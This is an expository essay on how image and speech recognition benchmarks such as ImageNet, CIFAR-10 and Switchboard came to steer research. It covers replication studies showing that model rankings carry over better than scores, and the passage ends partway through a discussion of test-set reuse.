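# Imperfect benchmarks and useful classifiers in image and speech recognition

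## What image and speech benchmarks measure, and how they came to steer research

Image recognition means naming what a photograph shows, and speech recognition means turning recorded speech into text. Programs for both learn from examples, which are photographs with a category name or recordings with a transcript. The category name or transcript is called the label, and the trained program is called a model, or a classifier if it picks one category from a fixed list. Researchers rank models by their scores on benchmarks, each of which consists of a shared dataset, a task and a scoring rule. The best-known image benchmark has been ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and for speech it was long Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations.

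Researchers use a benchmark score as a proxy for the quantity that matters because the score is easier to measure. A company that sells dictation software wants to know how many words its customers will have to correct next year. Today, it can instead measure how many words the software gets wrong on a fixed set of recordings, which other people made, often long ago. The two numbers can differ greatly, yet for about forty years benchmark scores have strongly influenced which ideas in the field attracted money, attention and imitators.

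### The training and test split

A program that merely memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them but could fail on everything else. Researchers therefore fit the model to one part of the labelled data, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set, which they hold back during training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

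Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to an input $x$, and $y_i$ for the correct label of the $i$-th of $n$ test examples. The test error is the share of them that the model gets wrong:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

The bracketed term counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What researchers would like to know is a different quantity, the probability of a mistake on an example that nobody has collected yet:

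$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x) \neq y\right]$$

Here $D$ is the population of photographs or recordings from which the test examples are randomly drawn. If the draw really is random and nobody used the test examples while building the model, $\hat{R}$ is correct on average and typically differs from $R$ by about $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. With a true error of 5% and 100,000 test images, the size of the test set in the ImageNet competition, that difference is 0.07 percentage points, so sampling error is a minor concern.

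The formula's assumptions are a larger problem. It assumes that the test set stays unseen, but research groups reuse the same one for years. It also assumes that future data will come from the distribution $D$, which the makers of the dataset often put together by hand. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how this happened with MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits from 1998. In the original collection, the training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again. Test error then became a sound estimate of the error on digits from this mix of employees and students, but the formula gives no guarantee for other people's handwriting.

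### Scoring a photograph and scoring a transcript

In the ImageNet competition, each image has one correct label out of 1,000. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Papers mostly report error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracy.

The looser top-5 rule allows for photographs that show more than one object. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp while the dataset lists only the lamp, and a model that answers "keyboard" first is hardly wrong. The choice of rule also makes a large difference to how accurate a model appears. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report a fairly small network with a top-1 error of 33.82%, about a third of the photographs, and a top-5 error of 13.34%, fewer than one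 in seven, on the same images.

Speech needs another measure, because a transcript can have too many words or too few. Scoring software lines up the system's output with a human reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ (a count here, unrelated to the data source above) and the inserted words $I$, and divides by the number of words $N$ in the reference. The result is the word error rate (WER):

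$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a caller says "she told me to call the bank before noon", and the recogniser writes "she told me call the bank be for noon".

| Reference | she | told | me | to | call | the | bank | before | – | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | she | told | me | – | call | the | bank | be | for | noon |
| Error | | | | deletion | | | | substitution | insertion | |

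That makes one error of each kind against nine reference words, so the WER is 3/9, or 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. It also counts each error equally, though dropping "to" does the caller no harm and transcribing "bank" as "tank" might. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) still lists WER among the field's standard metrics and Switchboard among its key benchmarks.

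### How DARPA made shared tests normal

Testing on common data began with handwriting. Around 1960, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters, but each had tried its method only on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other groups' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it got 19.6% on the new data, according to *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang's (2024) history of benchmarking. When Bledsoe tried the data himself, he trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other ten, which is probably the first training and test split on record.

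Highleyman thought his cards were a temporary and incomplete standard. Other laboratories wanted them anyway, and he offered to mail copies for the cost of reproduction and postage.

A shortage of money turned this habit into the normal way to judge research. John Pierce, also of Bell Labs, wrote of speech recognition, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He complained that the work used a lot of money and produced no sure knowledge. American support dried up, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, stayed out of the field for about ten years from the mid-1970s.

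Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in 1986 by putting evaluation first. The rules, described in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), addressed Pierce's complaint quite directly. Every team worked on the same precisely defined task with the same data, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the scoring. When the results came out, the teams had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

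Few people liked the regular tests at first. Sceptics in government said that measuring would not turn water into gasoline, and researchers compared the tests to first grade. But officials with no training in acoustics could follow a falling error rate, and Orr and Kang argue that this let funders stop relying on the engineers' own accounts. Researchers came to accept the tests because, with a scoring script and held-out data, they could change one part of a system, see whether the error fell, and keep the change if it did. People who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. An abstract from the AAAS (2011) meeting describes the scheme as a guard against fraud that turned out to be a very good way for researchers to learn from each other.

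TIMIT, one of the first datasets from the programme, is named after Texas Instruments and MIT. A prototype appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988. TIMIT holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, mostly Texas Instruments employees, who each read ten sentences such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." It already came with fixed training and test sets.

The tasks got harder as the systems improved. They moved from commands with a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar to newspaper text read aloud, then to broadcast news, and then to telephone conversation, for which Switchboard supplied the data from the 1990s on. In a Switchboard recording, two strangers talk without a script about a topic the organisers gave them, so their speech is full of hesitations, restarts and half sentences.

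By then the method had spread well beyond DARPA's own contractors. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. They consider this a clear improvement over debates that the highest-paid person in the room tended to win. They also worry that the literature is becoming one big leaderboard, where a paper can get published for a better number without explaining why the number improved.

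### ImageNet and the result of 2012

Image researchers had their own yearly competition, PASCAL VOC, from 2005. In 2010 it covered 20 kinds of object in 19,737 images. ImageNet was an attempt to cover most English nouns, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers built it.

They took the categories from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree, with "chair" below "furniture". For each category they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr and several search engines. Because a search engine returns only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, they added variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

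The last step was to remove the wrong images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one category and marked which images contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on the category, since it takes fewer votes to agree on a cat than on a Burmese cat. To set this number, the makers first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images from each category, then used those votes to work out how much agreement an image needed. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years, according to *Datasets*, and by August 2014 the collection had reached 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

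The competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, used a small part of this. From 2012 on it had 1,000 fixed categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning, and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so teams uploaded their predictions and learned the results at the end. The selection of categories is peculiar in that 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 other categories with breeds to see whether systems could make fine distinctions.

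Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Workers had labeled the images by confirming or rejecting a proposed label, so the check shows that the named object is somewhere in the picture, but not that a person with no prompt would have chosen that name. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) concluded that this way of collecting labels causes a systematic mismatch between the benchmark and the task it stands for.

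The early winners of the competition computed hand-designed features, such as patterns of edges, and passed them to a standard classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers of adjustable weights that learned its own features from the pixels. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

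LeNet, a network of the same general type, had read MNIST digits in the 1990s but had not clearly outperformed its rivals. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, the best version of LeNet-5 and a support vector machine, a type of classifier with a tidier mathematical theory, both had 0.8% error. *Datasets* gives such results as one reason interest in neural networks faded during that decade. The 2012 lead of almost eleven percentage points on a thousand categories was much harder to dismiss, and other groups switched to neural networks quickly. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, was much deeper and had a top-5 error of 6.66%.

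Benchmarks had helped steer the field away from neural networks, and a bigger, harder benchmark then steered it back, though no theorem had settled the matter in between. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the resulting norm the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

### Two claims of human-level performance

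Error rates were falling so fast that the obvious next step was to compare them with human error rates. About a decade ago, Microsoft researchers made two claims based on such comparisons, and both became milestones in the field.

The first came in February 2015, when He and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set and compared it with a human error of 5.1%. The team reached 4.94% by combining the outputs of several networks; the best single network had an error of 5.71%. The human figure comes from one person, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 of the test images. By the formula given earlier, an estimate from that many images is typically off by nearly 0.6 percentage points, and the claimed lead was 0.16. The task was also odd, because the person had to pick the right names from a list of 1,000. Someone who confuses a Norfolk terrier with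 a Norwich terrier loses points, though few people would call that a failure of eyesight.

The second claim concerned telephone speech and rested on a more careful measurement of human performance. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, noted that the usual figure for human error, 4%, went back to a "personal communication" that nobody could trace further. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed them and a second corrected the transcript. To measure human error again, the team added the NIST 2000 test recordings to one week's batch without telling the firm. The transcribers heard the same short segments that the system received. The test consisted of Switchboard calls between strangers and CallHome calls between friends and relatives.

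| Word error rate | Professional transcribers | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CallHome | 11.3% | 11.0% |

"Human" here means a professional working at an ordinary pace. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on a different test set, in which extremely careful transcribers differed from one another on only 4.1 to 4.5% of the words, while quick transcribers differed on 9.6%. If those figures carried over, a system that beat the working professional by 0.1 points would still make more errors than a careful transcriber.

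Researchers at IBM were not convinced and organised their own human transcription. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that parity was within reach but not yet achieved on Switchboard, and "a distant dream" on CallHome. Nearly all the available training data resembled Switchboard, so the machine had little training on family calls like those in CallHome, whereas people were used to them. Church and Hestness point out more generally that when a test finds no difference between human and machine, this does not show that there is none.

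Even when the figures were reliable, they measured accuracy on one collection of photographs and two of telephone calls. Accuracy often fell on new images or other kinds of speech, so the scores were poor guides to how well a system would do elsewhere. Yet the systems that researchers chose by those scores, and the methods behind them, went into phones, photo libraries and dictation software, where millions of people found them useful.

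## The order of models carries over better than their scores

A benchmark score can be a poor estimate of how often a system will be right and still show which of two systems is better, much as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too low still shows which of two people is heavier. If ImageNet scores work this way, that would help explain how a competition on one collection of photographs could lead to useful products. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this idea directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a decade's worth of models on them.

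### New photographs from the old recipe

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers took the pictures from a much larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to sort them. Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from the same collection, keeping the same mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team then sorted them using the instructions given to the original students. The team ended up with 2,000 new pictures.

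For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr again, taking only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals because cars and mobile phones had changed in appearance since then. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged the candidates, as they had for the original. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team mixed in original ImageNet pictures to measure their selection frequencies too, then chose ten new pictures per class with a similar spread of frequencies, 10,000 in all. They modelled the new set on ImageNet's validation set rather than the competition's hidden test set, because most papers measure accuracy on the validation set.

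All the models did worse on the new pictures. The paper reports accuracy drops of 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, though one of the best ImageNet networks dropped by slightly less than 11.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet (top-1)** | | | | |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
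| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |

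On a fresh set of pictures from the same website as the original test set, the top-5 accuracy of the best ImageNet network fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the competition's 2013 winner. That drop is far larger than the 0.16-point lead over a human that Microsoft claimed in 2015.

The order of the models, however, hardly changed. Anyone who had picked a network by its old ImageNet accuracy would have picked one of the best on the new pictures too. A straight line describes the relation between the two accuracies well:

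$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

For AlexNet, the line gives 1.11 × 56.5 − 20.2 = 42.5%, and the measured value is 44.0%. For ResNet-152, a much deeper network from 2015, it gives 66.7%, and the measured value is 67.0%. The line fits less well at the bottom of the table, where it gives 18.8% for Fisher vectors and the measured value is 24.1%. A straight line in percentages has to fail at low accuracies, because this one reaches zero for a model that gets 18% of the original pictures right.

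### Three possible reasons for the drop

To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the population it came from, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be their new counterparts. As before, $\hat{R}$ is the error on a test set and $R$ the error on the whole population. The rise in a model's error is then

$$\hat{R}_{S'} - \hat{R}_{S} = \underbrace{(R_{D} - \hat{R}_{S})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{D'} - R_{D})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{S'} - R_{D'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

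The population errors cancel out, so the equation is true of any model. The difficulty is to find out which term is large.

The generalization gap is the difference in accuracy due to which pictures happened to be sampled. No model was developed using the new pictures, so ordinary sampling theory applies. With 10,000 pictures, the measured accuracy is within about one point of the true value in 95% of cases, so random sampling cannot explain an eleven-point drop.

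The adaptivity gap is the inflation in scores from adaptive overfitting, which happens when researchers repeatedly choose models using the same test set. Most people in the field would have blamed this for the drop. The distribution gap arises if the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones, for instance by being harder. Scores from a single model are not enough to separate the two gaps, because $R_D$ is unknown, but the gaps should affect old and new models differently.

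Newer networks were developed after more trials on the same test pictures. If those trials had inflated the scores, newer networks' scores would be inflated more, and each point gained on the old test set would correspond to less than a point on the new one. The slope of the line relating new accuracy to old would then be below 1, and in a bad enough case accuracy on the new pictures would stop rising. The actual slope is 1.11 for ImageNet, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19, and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, PNASNet led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old pictures and by 28.2 on the new ones. Overfitting should have been worse on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for many laboratories to tune on, yet its slope is steeper.

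A slope above 1 does not make the newer networks sturdier by every measure. PNASNet's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, a factor of 1.6, while AlexNet's rose from 43.5% to 56.0%, a factor of 1.3. But the case against overfitting requires only that newer networks keep their lead on pictures nobody could have tuned to, and they do. Recht and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that if reusing the test set had lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, the slope would be unaffected. To rule this out, someone would need pictures that the makers of ImageNet had randomly set aside at the start, and the team knew of none.

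The distribution gap is therefore the most likely cause, and a further experiment shows how easily such a gap can arise. The team built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. They checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
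|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with a frequency of 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most-selected pictures of each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing how the team chose among correctly labelled pictures shifted accuracy by 14 points. This is about the same as the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the neural networks after AlexNet.

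One number in the table is puzzling, because the original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been about as easy or even a bit easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points to noise in the measured frequencies, since only a handful of workers judged each picture. A picture that 60% of all workers would select still gets at least seven votes out of ten more than a third of the time. Fresh Flickr results may well contain more doubtful pictures than a collection that workers had already cleaned. If so, many new pictures with a measured frequency of 0.7 had a lower true frequency, and the new set was harder than its makers intended.

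Recht and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10 and found no significant difference in their accuracy on the old and new pictures. They could not identify what makes the new pictures harder for models.

### Why the accuracies might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues also suggested a simple way in which such a line could come about. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy $a$ on the whole set works out as

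$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Now take two test sets with different means and spreads. Undo the S-curve by applying its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, to both accuracies (statisticians call this the probit scale). The skill $s$ then drops out, and a straight line remains:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \quad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

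Harder new pictures make $v$ negative and lower every model's accuracy without changing the models' order. This scale also fits the measured accuracies better than plain percentages do, from the weakest model to the strongest. Recht and colleagues stress that the mathematical model is only an illustration. It assumes that a single number captures how good a network is. If one network were better at dogs in snow and another at dogs indoors, their order could depend on how many pictures of each kind the test contained.

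In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on test data of the same kind as the training data (in-distribution) with its accuracy on data of a different kind (out-of-distribution). The models included modern neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. For several of their comparisons, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line on the probit scale accounts for.

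| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered household objects | Same objects, other lighting and textures | 0.975 |
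| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same pictures with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

In most of these cases, a model's score on familiar data predicts its score on unfamiliar data quite precisely, even though the two may be far apart. On CIFAR-10, this held for neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods, for models trained on 1% or 80% of the training pictures, and whether or not the team stopped training early. These differences moved a model along the line relating the two scores, but not off it. Earlier attempts to make models more robust, for instance by training them on deliberately distorted pictures, had also mostly failed to lift them above the line. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports the same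 pattern for systems that answer questions about a text. Their scores dropped on texts from new sources, but their order often stayed the same.

The line is weak for wildlife cameras when networks are trained from scratch, though Miller and colleagues list this among their successes. It breaks down on a medical dataset, Camelyon17, where a model must decide whether a small patch of breast tissue contains tumour. The out-of-distribution patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains and photographs its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% on the new one. A laboratory could not use the in-distribution score to tell a useful model from a worthless one. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the problem.

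Experiments with random pixel noise suggest one reason the line breaks. Neighbouring pixels in a natural picture tend to vary together, but ordinary noise changes each pixel independently. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same statistical pattern as the pictures, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This agrees with their simplified mathematical model, in which the line holds if the new data vary in the same directions as the old, only more or less strongly. The model does not explain the hospital slides, and they do not claim that it does. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better scores do worse on new data.

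Extra training data from elsewhere sometimes lifts a model off the line. Networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 had a smaller drop in score between the old and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures than networks trained on CIFAR-10, so part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10 itself. Their scores still fell, which fits with the new pictures being harder. On satellite images, networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the task's own data did better on both tests but stayed on the same line. On wildlife camera images, the same training put them on a different line. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet helps with a camera in a new position because it shows animals from many angles, whereas satellite images are all taken from straight above.

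### ImageNot, a benchmark built to be different

All the image networks discussed so far were trained on the benchmark's own pictures or closely related ones, so it remains unclear whether researchers using ImageNet found designs that are good in general or designs that happen to suit ImageNet. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) calls this a matter of external validity, meaning whether progress on one benchmark carries over to other problems. External validity could be poor even without any overfitting.

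In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) imagined that the field had spent the 2010s competing on a very different dataset. They built one with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class, about the size of ImageNet, and changed nearly everything else. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web, instead of Flickr searches. The classes were nouns that ImageNet does not contain, such as "cleats" and "batter". The pictures were labeled by RoBERTa, a text-only language model, instead of by people. It compared each caption with the dictionary definition of a class, and the pictures with the best-matching captions became the examples.

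Many of the resulting labels are wrong, and the best network gets about 60% of the test pictures right, compared with 85% on ImageNet. The two collections also look different enough that a network trained to tell which one a picture came from is right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. Knowing the ImageNet ranking could tempt an experimenter to keep adjusting a network until it landed in its expected place, so they fixed the tuning rules in advance. Every network got the same number of trial runs over the same few settings. The range of settings could widen only if some network failed to learn at all, and then it widened for every network.

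The nine designs finished in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and their relative improvements were also similar. The best network was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet on both datasets (85% against 57% on ImageNet, and 60% against 40% on ImageNot). Across all nine, the relative improvements on the two datasets fall on a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The gain in percentage points was smaller on ImageNot, about 20 instead of 28, so the improvements match only when measured as a proportion of AlexNet's accuracy.

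Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that there may be nothing special about ImageNet as a benchmark except its size and variety. They caution that, with equal and limited tuning, the networks may not have reached their best on ImageNot, while others had more than ten years to tune them for ImageNet. They also note that networks of similar strength can have overlapping margins of error, so their exact order is less certain than it looks. When they trained the same designs on the small CIFAR-10, the margins of most of the top networks did overlap, although the order held on average. They claim only that ImageNot ranks designs well. It was worse than ImageNet for training networks that would later work on CIFAR-10, and the scores did not carry over.

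There are two more reasons for doubt. The nine designs are famous because they were large improvements, which are easier to rank than the small improvements reported in most papers. And although ImageNot differs from ImageNet, it still consists of captioned pictures from the web.

### Six practical tasks

People who apply image recognition rarely train a network from scratch. They take one already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own, usually much smaller, collection of images. They need to know whether a network with a better ImageNet score is also a better starting point.

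Early evidence suggested that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other datasets. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, fine-tuned 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, flowers, pets and aircraft. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.96. It rose to 0.99 when they left each network as it was and trained only a simple classifier on its output. But the 0.99 depended on training all the networks the same way. With the versions their makers had published, the correlation was low and not significant. A few training settings caused the difference, though they changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

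Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 of those datasets came from the web. They instead picked six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose, including four from competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations offer their data to outside teams. They then fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%, and tried many settings to find the best for each.

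| Task | Slope above 70% ImageNet accuracy | Rank correlation with ImageNet, all 19 networks | Rank correlation with the other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Eye disease in photographs of the retina | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
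| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

A slope of 0.11 means that a network scoring ten points higher on ImageNet tends to score 1.1 points higher on the task, on a scale of 0 to 100. For four of the six tasks, that gain is half a point or less. Older gains on ImageNet did carry over. On cassava leaves, AlexNet got 82.6% and VGG-13, a design from 2014, got 89.0%, which no later network beat. On the wildlife cameras, VGG-16 got 75.9%, while EfficientNet B4, from 2019, got 73.5% despite scoring ten points higher on ImageNet.

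Results on the satellite images were probably flat because the networks had hit a ceiling, as most of them got more than 99%. On the retina photographs, they still had room to improve. The score for that task measures agreement with doctors, with 1 for perfect agreement, and the winner of the Kaggle competition reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues submitted their own networks to the same leaderboard and raised the score of ResNet-50 from 0.867 to 0.900 without a newer design, by using stronger data augmentation. This means that the network trains on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which in this case were rotated or had their colours shifted. In a related comparison that also used more training data, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890.

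Augmentation also has limits. On wildlife cameras, it raised ResNet-50's score from 72.0% to 73.6% but did little for two networks of a newer type. One kind of augmentation during the original ImageNet training improved the ImageNet score but did not help on the practical tasks. Fang and colleagues ran these comparisons on only two of the six tasks. Some evidence for cassava leaves comes from the winning Kaggle team, whose three networks, each of a different design, scored between 88.8% and 89.5% separately, while a combination of networks scored 91.3%.

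### What fits together and what does not

The results seem to conflict partly because the two papers made different comparisons. Miller and colleagues also used satellite and wildlife pictures, but they compared two tests of the same task, such as naming land use in earlier and later years. For the satellite pictures, the relationship between scores on the two tests was almost perfectly linear. Fang and colleagues compared scores on ImageNet with scores on a different task. A score on old satellite pictures can therefore be a good guide to the score on new ones, even if an ImageNet score is not.

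The source of the pictures explains more. The 12 datasets on which better ImageNet networks did better came from the web, and so did ImageNot. Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the older study with their own procedure and again found a strong correlation, so their procedure doesn't explain the difference. They suspect that a large enough network trained on enough web pictures will do well on any other web pictures, but that this does not help with microscope images. Their own table does not quite fit this explanation. By a standard statistical measure, the microscope images differ from ImageNet more than the other five datasets do, yet they have the steepest slope. The slope for cassava leaves, which farmers could photograph with a cheap camera, is close to zero.

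The age of the models cannot alone explain why the studies differ. Early progress may have been more general than later progress, since the jump from AlexNet to VGG helped on all six tasks, and the ImageNot ranking includes that jump. But the 16 networks in the older transfer study all had ImageNet accuracies above 70%, the same range in which Fang and colleagues found so little benefit, and their gains still carried over to web pictures.

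The rank correlations for the six tasks are all positive, so a network that scored higher on ImageNet was still somewhat more likely to be the better choice. But if switching to a newer network brings only half a point, it may not be worth paying for.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust ImageNet as a guide to better designs. Salaudeen and Hardt think that worries about its external validity may be overstated, while Fang and colleagues want researchers to look for methods directly on practical data. Their experiments differ in the number of pictures as well as the source. ImageNot offers a million training pictures, while the six practical datasets have between about 3,000 and 46,000. The number may well matter. When Kornblith and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.86 on their larger datasets but only 0.29, which is not significant,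 on those with fewer than 10,000 pictures. Training the same nine designs on a million microscope or satellite images would help to show whether the source or the number of pictures explains the different results, but neither team did this. For now, a clinic that wants to read retina photographs would do better to compare networks by their rank on the other five practical tasks, where the rank correlation is 0.70, than by their ImageNet scores, where it is 0.30.

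## Why years of reuse and wrong labels did not ruin ImageNet

For more than ten years, researchers have compared image models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, and the most recent relabelling found a wrong label on about one in eight of them. Reuse lets people choose models that do well on these particular pictures by luck, and a wrong label can count a right answer as an error. Either problem could have made the rankings worthless, but newer models kept their lead on the rebuilt test sets, and correcting the labels leaves much of the order in place. Theorists can only partly explain why reuse did so little harm. Wrong labels do more harm than reuse, mainly when people compare models of different kinds or build a test out of pictures that models get wrong.

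### What statistical theory promises

Suppose a laboratory finishes $k$ models before anyone looks at the $n$ test pictures. For one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

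$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$, a single model's score is within 0.6 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. For a million models, we can have the same confidence that all the scores are within 1.3 points of their true values at once. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $k$, the number of models.

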